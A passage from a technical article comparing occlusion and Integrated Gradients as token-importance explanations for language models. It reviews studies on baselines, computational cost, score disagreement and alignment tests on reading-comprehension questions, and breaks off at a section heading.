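Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability that the language model assigns to each replacement. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the word "forced" scores highly with this method but not with deletion. Replacing it with "warm" or "beautiful" makes the classifier give the positive label a probability close to 1, whereas "old" and "cold" leave its prediction negative. Both methods make legitimate comparisons, but their results can differ greatly because deletion tests the classifier with no word in that position, while the averaged score compares "forced"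 with plausible replacements.

Substitution can also underrate important words. Given "pre-Code" and the film's title, a good language model might replace 1932 with 1931, 1933, or 1932 again. None of these would change which film is older, so the year could score close to zero even if the model being explained compares the dates. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) describes a related limit, which is that some replacements would make sense only if another part of the text changed too.

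*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapts substitution to generative models. The method replaces a random 30% of the tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. If the probability of the next token falls, the method raises the importance scores of the replaced tokens and lowers those of the others. It repeats these steps with new random selections until the original next token stays among the model's top three predictions even when the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores are replaced. Because the method replaces many tokens at once, its scores are not the differences in the occlusion formula, and a token's score can rise because of the effect of another token in the same selection.

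### When a drop measures surprise

Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." positive, but it labels "It's a .", which is ungrammatical, negative. Deleting other words can also make the sentence ungrammatical, so words may score highly whether or not they express sentiment. In a negative review, such deletions leave the label negative, so even the harshest words can score zero.

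Replacing a token can lower the model's output because information is missing or because the new input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A common objection to occlusion scores is that nobody can tell which of these caused the drop. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think this objection is too weak, because for a particular trained model, replacing the token caused the drop in either case. They object instead that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but it may reflect something else.

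The paper illustrates this with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, an input this training never included. Each word's score is the model's output for that word minus its output for the mask token. The output for the mask token depends largely on the model's starting weights and other chance factors in training, so two equally accurate models could give the same word quite different scores.

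Occlusion scores automatically meet the agreement requirement in Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, because each score is the effect of replacing a token. Their faithfulness therefore depends entirely on validity, meaning whether training prepared the model for the altered text. Removing a token shows only the effect of that particular edit, although Bau Lab calls token removal "ground truth" for checking other methods.

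Hase and colleagues propose adding a copy of each training example that keeps only 5% to 50% of its tokens. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points and raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points. It also removed nearly all the differences between replacement methods. However, this training produces a new model, so it can't make an existing chatbot's occlusion scores more valid.

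### How much the replacement matters

Harbecke and Alt compared the scores from likely-word substitution with those from deletion. The average correlation within a sentence was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammaticality makes sense because deleting a word can directly change whether a sentence is grammatical.

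Hase and colleagues tested which replacements disturb a model least. They altered 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa fell. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. With zero vectors, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences was up to 10.45 points lower than with masks, and with likely words, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the text is less familiar to the model. This measure is doubtful for likely words, because replacing "masterpiece" with "failure" produces a familiar sentence with a different correct label.

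In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested explanations based on attention weights or gradients, but not occlusion scores. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation scored highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with text from other examples. They did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of these sets that it beat at preserving the model's original prediction. Win rates differed by up to 44 percentage points between the two replacement methods.

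The 44-point gap comes from attention explanations for Llama 3.2 3B on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Their win rate was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6%, worse than chance, with replacement text. Gradient explanations for the same model and data had a win rate of 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with replacement text. Across 21 combinations of a model and a short-text dataset, the median gap for attention explanations was only 1.7 points.

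Masking had a larger effect in a smaller test of 100 film-review sentences. Attention explanations for GPT-2, a decoder-only model, had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion but 12.9% when a token for unknown words replaced the removed text. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that masking makes decoder-only models produce degenerate outputs. All these tests altered 80% of the text, so the differences may overstate the effect of the replacement method when occlusion alters a single token.

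### The cost on long inputs

Occlusion takes about one forward pass per token, while IG with 50 steps takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes for a text of any length. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so IG takes about as much computation as 150 forward passes. For a single target score, occlusion therefore takes less computation than IG only for texts shorter than about 150 tokens.

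However, occlusion has an advantage for generated answers. One forward pass gives the probability of every token in a fixed answer, so the same $n + 1$ passes score all $n$ prompt tokens for the whole answer. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200, occlusion takes 1,001 forward passes, while IG takes 10,000 backward passes.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reduced the cost for questions about long documents, where they score sentences or paragraphs. They combined several shortcuts:

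- **Caching:** in a decoder-only model, removing a sentence can't affect the calculations for earlier text, so the program stores and reuses them. This saves about half the computation in theory and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice, without changing the scores beyond small rounding errors.
- **Working from paragraphs to sentences:** the program removes whole paragraphs first and then tests sentences only in the highest-scoring ones. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping the top two paragraphs takes ten runs on the full text and 20 on a text one fifth as long, instead of 100 on the full text.
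- **Using a smaller model:** a small model from the same family scores the large model's answer. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, sentence scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model.

Together, these shortcuts can make the method more than 300 times as fast. The paragraph shortcut assumes that the score for removing a paragraph is roughly the sum of its sentences' scores. On the Wikipedia questions, the two had a correlation of 0.97. Scores in the worked example don't add up, but this correlation suggests that the problem need not be severe for larger units of text.

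The smaller model is a riskier shortcut for finding out how the large model reasons. Liu and colleagues found that their fast scores agreed more closely with the sentences people marked than with the large model's own scores. A small model may pick out the sentences any reader would choose but miss a quirk of the large one, such as a reliance on the word "pre-Code". *Jevidence* instead trains a method to predict leave-one-out scores from the attention weights of the model under study.

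Liaw and colleagues estimate all the scores with a number of runs that doesn't depend on the length of the text. They treat removal as gradual, with a weight of 0 leaving a token in place and a weight of 1 hiding it completely. The gradient at 0 gives a first estimate of the effect of removal, but it can be far off. In the worked example, the estimated drop in the output from removing $a$ is 0.027, about a tenth of the true drop. They therefore also estimate how the gradient changes by probing the model in random directions. They then compute exact values for the scores whose estimates seem least reliable.

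The error guarantee holds only if these higher-order corrections shrink quickly, a condition called stability. Halving the tolerated error then roughly doubles the number of runs, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do substantially better. Their measurements on Llama 3.2 1B were consistent with stability when they hid tokens by reducing attention, but they warn that other ways of hiding a token may not meet the condition.

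## Why the two scores disagree, and how much they disagree in practice

In the sigmoid example, IG and occlusion gave different scores even though both used the same model, input and meaning of "absent". The methods differ in how they treat effects that words have only in combination. For a simple class of functions, a short calculation gives the exact size of the difference.

### A formula for the difference

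Suppose that each token $i$ is either present, $x_i = 1$, or absent, $x_i = 0$. Every function of such inputs is a sum of products,

$$F(x) = \sum_{S} d_S \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of tokens. The coefficient $d_S$ is the effect that the tokens in $S$ have together, beyond the effects of the smaller sets within it. For two tokens,

$$d_{ab} = F(a \text{ and } b) - F(a \text{ only}) - F(b \text{ only}) + F(\text{neither}).$$

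If $S$ contains two or more tokens and $d_S$ is not zero, those tokens interact.

Start with every token present. Occluding token $i$ sets $x_i$ to 0, which removes every product that contains it. Its score is therefore

$$\text{occlusion}_i = \sum_{S \ni i} d_S.$$

For IG with an all-zero baseline, every token has the value $\alpha$ at each point on the line. The gradient of a product of $|S|$ tokens with respect to one of them is $\alpha^{|S|-1}$, and the average of this from 0 to 1 is $1/|S|$. So

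$$\text{IG}_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{d_S}{|S|}.$$

IG and occlusion give the same score for the effect a token has on its own. They differ only on interactions, because IG divides an interaction's effect equally among the tokens involved, while occlusion assigns the full effect to each of them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose output is 24. Setting any input to zero makes the output zero, so each input has an occlusion score of 24. IG with a zero baseline gives each input a score of 8.

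The table shows three functions of two tokens, with both tokens present.

| Function | Sum of products | IG scores | Occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: 1 if both are present | $ab$ | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| OR: 1 if at least one is present | $a + b - ab$ | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| Exclusive or: 1 if exactly one is present | $a + b - 2ab$ | 0 and 0 | −1 and −1 |

A model that names the right film only when it has both dates behaves like AND. If the passage gives the same date twice and one mention is enough, the two mentions behave like OR. Exclusive or (XOR) is less common in language, but double negatives behave this way. "It is not untrue" affirms a claim, and removing either "not" or "un" turns it into a denial.

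IG gives two tokens the same scores whether the model's answer requires both of them (AND) or just one (OR). Occlusion scores those two cases differently, but it gives the tokens in OR the same scores as tokens that don't affect the answer. IG gives the tokens in exclusive or the same scores as tokens that don't affect the answer.

Interactions can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a model's target score is $ab + 0.6c$, where $a$ and $b$ stand for the two dates and $c$ for the word "pre-Code". A correct IG calculation gives each date 0.5 and "pre-Code" 0.6, so a reader might conclude that the model relies mainly on a shortcut. A correct occlusion calculation gives each date 1 and "pre-Code" 0.6, which suggests that the dates matter most.

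### Comparing two numbers

The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is closer to what the film question requires. With $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a zero baseline, the IG scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Occlusion gives both inputs a score of 1, because replacing either with 0 lowers the minimum from 1 to 0.

For the years 1932 and 2003, occlusion likewise gives both a score of 1932. But its disagreement with IG depends on the baseline. If 1968 stands for a missing year, both methods give −36 to 1932 and 0 to 2003. In occlusion, replacing 1932 with 1968 raises the minimum by 36, and replacing 2003 with 1968 leaves it unchanged. Both methods' scores now imply that 2003 has no importance, even though the program compares it with 1932 every time.

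A program could also compare the dates by subtracting one from the other. Subtraction is linear, so the two methods would agree for any shared baseline. Neither agreement nor disagreement between the methods is evidence of whether a model makes a comparison.

These examples are only illustrations, because a transformer receives "1932" as one or more embeddings, not as a number. An embedding of zeros does not represent the year 0, and halving the embedding of "1932" does not produce the year 966.

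### Further sources of disagreement in a transformer

The formula for IG relies on the function being a sum of products all the way from the baseline to the input, including both ends. The minimum function doesn't meet this condition. If each number is either kept or replaced with 0, $\min(1, 3)$ behaves exactly like AND, and the formula predicts an IG score of ½ for each number. The actual scores are 1 and 0 because IG also depends on the function's values between the baseline and the input, which occlusion never uses.

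The effect is small in the sigmoid example, where the formula predicts 0.473 for $a$ and 0.251 for $b$, against actual IG scores of 0.483 and 0.241. It can be much larger in a language model, where the points between the baseline and the input are blends of embeddings that did not appear in training. Harbecke and Alt argue that only real sequences of tokens have any probability of occurring, so a model's behaviour between them need not be relevant to its decisions. They conclude that explanations of language models should not use gradients. Occlusion has a milder form of the same problem, since deleting a word often leaves an unnatural sentence.

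Transformers also contain many interactions between tokens. An attention block multiplies information from two tokens to get a weight, then multiplies that weight by information from one of them. After several layers, an interaction can involve much of the passage, and IG gives each token a smaller share when more tokens are involved.

Researchers often increase the disagreement by giving the two methods different settings. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), IG uses a baseline of zeros and the L2 norm, while occlusion uses the mask token and keeps the sign of the change in the logit. A token that lowers the correct answer's logit can then have a high positive IG score and a negative occlusion score. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) makes the comparison fairer by using the padding token's embedding as the replacement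 in both methods.

### Direct measurements of IG against occlusion

Few studies report a correlation between IG and occlusion themselves. The fullest figures are in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, which gives a longer account of Harbecke and Alt's experiments on RoBERTa. For each sentence, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of word scores, then averaged the results across sentences. A value of 1 means one set of scores is a scaled and shifted copy of the other, and 0 means no linear relation.

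| Task | IG and deletion | IG and unknown-word token | IG and likely-word substitution | Deletion and unknown-word token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Grammaticality | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

IG and occlusion are positively but only weakly correlated on all three tasks. Even at a correlation of 0.37, a straight-line prediction of one set of scores from the other would explain only about 14% of the variation. The last column compares two versions of occlusion that differ only in how they remove a word. Their scores also differ considerably, with a correlation of only 0.35 on grammaticality, so IG could hardly agree closely with both.

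In one example from these experiments, the model correctly labels the sentence "good film, but very glum" as positive. Deleting words, or replacing them with the unknown-word token, gives almost all the importance to "good", while IG gives most of it to the second clause. The highest scores are nearly the same, 0.98 for deletion and 0.96 for IG, so a reader who saw only one heat map couldn't tell that the other method disagrees.

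In a study by You et al., the two scores agreed even less. The researchers hid one token at a time from BERT's attention, recorded the change in the predicted label's logit, and compared these changes with the IG scores. The average correlation was −0.05 for film-review sentences and 0.00 for full-length reviews. It was −0.37 in a small network that classified handwritten digits using attention without a softmax.

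Another method that works backwards through the network agreed better with occlusion on the same film-review sentences, with a correlation of 0.52. It passes the output score back layer by layer, treating the attention weights as fixed. You and colleagues do not state the baseline or the number of steps they used for IG on text, and these settings may explain part of its poor result. They also rescaled each set of scores to sum to 1. If they divided by the signed total, a negative total would have reversed the sign of the correlation for that text and could have pulled the average towards zero.

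For film-review sentences, the direct figures range from −0.05 to 0.37. The two experiments used different models, target scores and ways of removing a token, and neither shows which of these differences matters most. All the models were classifiers, so the figures don't show how far the methods would agree on questions about a passage.

### IG compared with other methods

Most studies of disagreement compare IG with methods other than occlusion. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared scoring methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using 500 examples from each of five datasets. The methods included LIME and Grad-SHAP. LIME masks many random subsets of the tokens, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses each token's weight in that model as its score. Grad-SHAP builds on the same calculation as IG.

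They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. This statistic takes every pair of tokens and checks whether two methods put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The table also includes results for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

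| Dataset | IG and LIME, DistilBERT | IG and LIME, LSTM | IG and Grad-SHAP, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.105 | 0.654 | 0.550 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.286 | 0.497 | 0.499 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.179 | 0.328 | 0.478 |
| Quora (question pairs) | 0.141 | 0.210 | 0.467 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.153 | 0.267 | 0.393 |

A tau of 0.105 means that IG and LIME put about 55% of token pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%. At a tau of 0.286, the figure is 64%. Even IG and Grad-SHAP order roughly a quarter of the pairs differently.

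None of these figures measures agreement between IG and occlusion. LIME masks many tokens at a time, so its score for a token also reflects contexts in which other tokens are missing. If LIME gave every random subset equal weight, and tokens interacted only in pairs, it would split each interaction equally between the two tokens, as IG does. The low agreement between IG and LIME must therefore have other causes as well, such as interactions among three or more tokens, the blended inputs on IG's path, or random error in LIME's samples.

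Agreement between methods depends on the type of model. An earlier version of the study, *Order in the Court* by Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), gives an average tau between methods of 0.109 for DistilBERT and 0.428 for the LSTM, leaving out attention-based explanations and pairs of closely related methods. DistilBERT was more accurate than the LSTM on all five datasets, so a failure to learn the tasks doesn't explain its lower agreement. This fits the idea that transformers have more complicated interactions, but the experiment didn't measure them.

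### When a low rank correlation is misleading

Kendall's tau weights every pair of tokens equally, but most tokens in a text have scores close to zero, and the order of those tokens is mostly noise.

In a text of 20 tokens, two methods might agree perfectly on the two most important tokens and give the other 18 tiny scores in random order. Of the 190 pairs of tokens, the 37 that include an important token are in the same order under both methods, and the other 153 cancel out on average. Kendall's tau therefore averages 37/190, or about 0.19. In a text of 100 tokens, it would be 0.04. A reader who looked only at the darkest words would see complete agreement in both cases.

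Neely and colleagues give a real example of this, a film-review sentence in which every method except IG highlights "technically". The heat maps look much alike, but the average tau between the methods is 0.01. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), which studies reasoning models, also reports that IG tracks the effects of edits less closely when the comparison includes every token, and suggests that the main reason is noise among low-scoring tokens.

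Noise can't explain all of the disagreement. Pearson correlation depends mostly on the large scores. In the 20-token example, if the important tokens score 1 and the others vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the correlation would be about 0.98. Yet Neely and colleagues obtained similar results with Pearson correlation, and the direct measurements of IG against occlusion all use it. The LSTM results also suggest that noise isn't the only cause. On full-length film reviews, tau between IG and LIME was 0.654 for the LSTM and 0.105 for DistilBERT, even though the measure and the kind of text were the same.

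Comparing only the highest-scoring tokens also reduces the influence of noise, and people who use these methods tend to do this. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction, and 24 thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features scored highest, in what order and with what sign.

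Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign. For example, suppose IG's top three tokens are "1932" (positive), "earlier" (positive) and "2003" (negative), and occlusion's are "1932", "2003" and "or", all positive. Feature agreement is 2/3, because the lists share the two years. Rank agreement and sign agreement are both 1/3, because "2003" differs in both position and sign.

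They applied the measures to an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic, comparing the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. This overstates the disagreement, because one extra word at the top of a list shifts all the words below it out of position. For comparison, two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02. Rank correlation over all words was higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods. IG correlated more strongly with other gradient methods than with the two perturbation methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. The study did not include occlusion or a transformer for text.

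The choice of $k$ also affects the result. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, compared six methods on a DistilBERT model that judged whether one sentence followed from another. For each token that at least one method placed in its top $k$, they calculated the share of methods that chose it, then averaged these shares. With two methods, the result is 1 if the lists match and 0.5 if they have nothing in common, so a value of 0.6 indicates little overlap. LIME and a version of SHAP, both perturbation methods, agreed most. Every pair that included IG or the gradient multiplied by the input was in the group that agreed least.

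Kamp and colleagues then let $k$ vary by sentence and method. They counted a token only if its score was above the sentence's average and higher than those of the tokens on either side. IG had about 7.3 such tokens per sentence, and SHAP had 4.5. Agreement between IG and the other methods was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than with fixed values of $k$ from 1 to 4, but no higher than with $k = 5$. A poorly chosen cut-off therefore accounts for a small part of IG's disagreement with the other methods.

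How much the two scores disagree may depend on whether we compare tokens or phrases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) cites earlier work in which methods highlighted different kinds of word but often the same phrase. If IG highlights "The" in "The Mask of Fu Manchu" and occlusion highlights "Manchu", a comparison of tokens counts a disagreement, although both words are in the same film title.

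### Preferences for certain positions and words

Some disagreement may come from biases in the methods that are unrelated to a text's content. Kamp, Bakker and Blok tested this by training BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only full stops and commas. The models had nothing to learn and performed at about chance. An unbiased method should therefore give the highest score to each position equally often over many sequences.

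The researchers measured how far each method was from an even spread across positions, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1. For BERT on full stops and commas, the distance was 0.53 for the plain gradient, 0.23 for LIME and 0.11 for Integrated Gradients (IG). The plain gradient strongly favoured certain positions, while IG was more even. In ModernBERT, however, IG chose full stops more often than commas.

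In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method that differed most from the others in which positions it selected also spread its selections least evenly across positions. The same was true of token types in four of the six combinations. Kamp, Bakker and Blok tentatively suggest that an explanation unlike all the others is more likely to be unreliable.

However, random labels don't guarantee that a model treats every position alike. Training could leave BERT more sensitive to the first token by chance, and a method that gave that token a higher score would then be correct. The researchers reduced this risk by training each model ten times from different starting points. They also found that different methods gave higher scores to different positions in the same model, which the model alone can't explain. But if a method gives the same position higher scores in all ten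 versions, the cause could still be BERT rather than the method.

They found similar patterns in natural text. They trained BERT and ModernBERT to detect causal statements in three-sentence texts, with the sentences arranged in every possible order, and both models reached F1 scores above 98%. For BERT, LIME mostly highlighted causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". For ModernBERT, IG highlighted some causal verbs, but also punctuation, words like "the" and topic words such as "climate". LIME's results are more plausible, but they may not be more faithful to what each model used, because even a highly accurate model can rely on topic words. The study did not test occlusion, so it can't show whether IG or occlusion has stronger biases.

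### What disagreement does and does not prove

Sarpong and Commey argue that methods that compute different quantities should not be expected to agree. In their terms, occlusion measures what a token adds when every other token is already present, while IG follows a path on which all the tokens appear together. They propose that a disagreement is informative about a model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, path and way of removing features. Otherwise, it reflects the researcher's choices.

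Before reporting a disagreement, a careful researcher would check that both methods explain the same output, score the same units (such as words or tokens), and use matching baselines. The researcher would also measure how much each method's scores change with more steps or samples, and would treat a difference as substantive only if it remained after these checks. Many published comparisons would fail the baseline check, including any that compare IG using a zero baseline with occlusion using a mask.

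The advice is sound, but the principle behind it is too strict for IG and occlusion, which can never fully meet the condition because occlusion has no path. When the two methods share a target score and a baseline, the difference between their scores can still reveal something about the model. For the two-token functions in the table, subtracting the IG score from the occlusion score and doubling the result gives the interaction exactly: 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for exclusive or. Neither score gives this number by itself, because IG scores are the same for AND and OR, and a token has an occlusion score of 1 both in AND and when it adds 1 on its own. In a transformer the calculation is less exact, because numerical error and the model's behaviour on blended inputs also contribute to the difference.

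Disagreement does not prove that either method is wrong, but Neely and colleagues conclude in *Order in the Court* that nobody can assume the methods are interchangeable. A statement such as "1932 was the most important word" is therefore incomplete unless it names the method, the baseline and the target score.

You et al. go further and treat occlusion as the ground truth. This is reasonable for measuring what happens when one token is removed. A correlation near zero then means that IG, with their settings, is a poor guide to the effects of removing single tokens. It doesn't show that occlusion gives a better account of the model's internal steps. Both methods satisfy implementation invariance, so they could agree perfectly without revealing whether a program compares the dates or looks up the answer.

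For the same reason, agreement with an established method is weak evidence that a new one is faithful. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using it as a test. Their 2022 paper suggests trying several methods and checking which explanations match human intuition for the task, but this check measures only plausibility. Users do need some procedure for resolving disagreements. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses about how to do this either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said the participant didn't know what to do.

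## A test of both scores against the steps of reading comprehension

When IG and occlusion disagree about a token, deciding which one reflects the model's reasoning takes separate evidence of how the model uses the token. Ray Choudhury and colleagues looked for this evidence by editing questions. If a model names the older film when the question contains "earlier" and the newer film when it contains "later", the word must have affected its answer, and a faithful saliency score should reflect that. In their tests on five models, the two methods gave nearly opposite results. IG scores matched expectations best in small models, and occlusion scores matched them best in large ones.

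The test is part of a broader proposed standard for language systems. Under this standard, a system has human-level competence at a task if it gives correct answers, relies mainly on information that a competent person would find relevant, and keeps doing both when the input changes in ways that wouldn't trouble such a person.

### Questions, models and edits

The comparison questions come from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two collections of questions about Wikipedia passages. Ray Choudhury and colleagues kept the questions that contain a comparative word, about 23,000 for training and 3,000 for validation. They gave the models only the two or three sentences needed for each answer.

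Coreference questions require a reader to work out what a word such as "he" refers to. For example, a passage might say that Barack Obama was the 44th president and then "He was born in Hawaii". To answer "Who was born in Hawaii?", a reader has to connect "He" with Obama. The coreference questions come from the Quoref dataset, with about 20,000 for training and 2,400 for validation.

The researchers tested five extractive models: BERT-small, BERT-medium, BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which resembles BERT-large but had different training.

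The researchers edited comparison questions by replacing the comparative word with its opposite, which reverses the correct answer. They swapped "earlier" with "later" and "older" with "younger", and changed "first" to "later" and "more recently" to "earlier".

For coreference questions, the researchers had to edit the passage, which they did by hand for 100 cases. In one passage, the composer Górecki mentions an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person who had an aunt there. The edit adds a nephew named Mike Wazowski and makes the aunt his instead of Górecki's, so the answer changes to Wazowski. Both names remain in the passage, so a model that always picks the most frequent name can't get both versions right.

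### The alignment score

For each question, the researchers checked two conditions:

- **Correct answers:** the model's answers to the original and edited versions both match the correct answers exactly.
- **Expected scores:** the tokens that should matter have a significantly higher average saliency score than the tokens that should not.

In a comparison question, the comparative words, such as "earlier" or "more recently", should matter. The tokens that should not matter are the rest of the question, excluding verbs and the names or values being compared. For the film question, these are "which", "film", "or" and two punctuation marks, if we count "came out" as the verb. In a coreference question, the passage's mentions of the relevant person or thing, such as "Barack Obama" and "He", should matter. The researchers compared these mentions with other words from the passage.

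The researchers used both methods to explain the score for the start of the answer, with the mask token as the baseline. They reduced IG to one number per token with the L2 norm. They chose occlusion partly because Atanasova and colleagues (2020) had rated it the best perturbation method for transformers, and IG because Ye and colleagues (2021) had found it among the most faithful gradient methods for extractive question answering.

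Ray Choudhury and colleagues used a one-tailed t-test at the 5% level to test whether the two groups of tokens differed significantly. The alignment score is the percentage of questions that meet both conditions. They take a high score as evidence that the saliency scores and the edited questions are both faithful explanations, and that the model performs the expected step.

They also checked how often the t-test found a difference between two random groups of tokens. The rate was 5.6% to 8.2% for occlusion and 5.2% to 7.3% for IG with the L2 norm. These rates are close to the roughly 5% expected by chance from a test at the 5% level, though the researchers describe the ideal rate as roughly zero. With two other ways of reducing IG to one number, the rates were 11.3% to 28.9%, which supports their choice of the L2 norm.

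### Opposite trends with model size

The tables show the alignment scores beside the models' F1 scores, which measure the average word overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones. The last column of the first table covers edited questions whose comparative words did not appear in the training questions.

| Comparison questions | IG alignment | Occlusion alignment | F1, original | F1, edited | F1, unfamiliar opposite |
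|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |
| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 |

| Coreference questions | IG alignment | Occlusion alignment | F1, original | F1, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.3 | 69.7 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
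| BERT-large | 12.5 | 58.3 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base | 21.4 | 42.9 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| BERT-medium | 81.8 | 36.4 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 83.3 | 33.3 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

On comparison questions, every model except BERT-small did almost as well on the edited versions as on the originals, but on coreference questions, F1 fell by 21 to 43 points. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that most of the models follow the expected strategy for comparison but not for coreference. They also tried answering the coreference questions with simple rules, such as finding the sentence most like the question and picking a name of the right type from it. The best rule had an F1 of 21.5 on the full validation set, against 50.9 for BERT-small, so even the weakest model used a better method.

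Unfamiliar opposites lowered RoBERTa-large's F1 from 98.9 to 77.2. BERT-base fell to 58.1, not far above what guessing between the two names would give. The researchers infer that the models learned specific words instead of the general idea of comparison. The cause could also be narrower, since a model might compare two dates correctly but not know that an unfamiliar word refers to the later one. Longer passages lowered F1 much less. With full paragraphs, RoBERTa-large's F1 was 96.4 on edited questions with familiar words.

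### Two explanations

Ray Choudhury and colleagues offer two explanations for the opposite trends. One is that IG does not reliably capture a model's reasoning. The larger models answer edited comparison questions well, so they evidently use the comparative word. Occlusion gives that word the expected importance more often than IG does.

The other explanation is that IG is faithful, and its high scores for comparative words such as "earlier" correctly show that the small models rely on them too heavily. BERT-small gave exactly the right answer to 87% of the original questions with "earlier", "first" or "older", but to only 28% of the others. These three words appear 2.1 times as often in the training data as the other comparative words combined.

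The alignment score can't distinguish between them because it tests the model and the saliency method together. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in studies where researchers make small changes to a text and judge a method unreliable if its scores change but the model's answer doesn't. The model may have reached the same answer in a different way, in which case the scores should change. Even a model that chose between two labels at random would repeat its answer half the time.

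Editing the comparison questions removes part of this uncertainty. The original and edited questions differ only in the comparative word, so if the model answers both correctly, that word must have affected its answer. In the two largest models, IG gave the word a significantly higher score in only about a third of the cases used to calculate the alignment score. This supports the explanation that IG is unreliable, although a word can affect the answer without its score passing the t-test.

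The figures for BERT-small give less support to the idea of over-reliance than they first seem to. Every edit turns one of the three frequent words into a less frequent one, or the reverse. If the validation questions have the same mix of words as the training data, accuracies of 87% and 28% imply the following averages:

$$\text{original: } \frac{2.1 \times 87 + 28}{3.1} = 68, \qquad \text{edited: } \frac{2.1 \times 28 + 87}{3.1} = 47.$$

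The reported F1 scores are 68.2 and 45.3, so the mix of words accounts for nearly all of the fall. An accuracy of 28% is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so when a question contains "later", BERT-small probably tends to name the film that would be correct for "earlier". A model that always named the older film, whatever the comparative word, would show the same pattern in a more extreme form. BERT-small may therefore respond too little to that word.

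The evidence from the other models is mixed. BERT-base and BERT-medium have IG alignment scores above 80 on comparison questions but still answer the edited versions well, so high IG scores for the comparative word aren't linked to poor answers when the words are familiar. With unfamiliar words, the three models with high IG alignment have F1 scores of 57 to 64, and the two with low IG alignment have scores of 69 and 77. This fits over-reliance, but the two better models are also the largest, and their size may explain the difference instead.

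Model size alone can't explain when IG fails, because BERT-base has an IG alignment score of 83.8 on comparison but only 21.4 on coreference. The coreference score might be lower because Quoref's passages are longer, or because the expected tokens are in the passage instead of the question.

### What happens when "earlier" is masked

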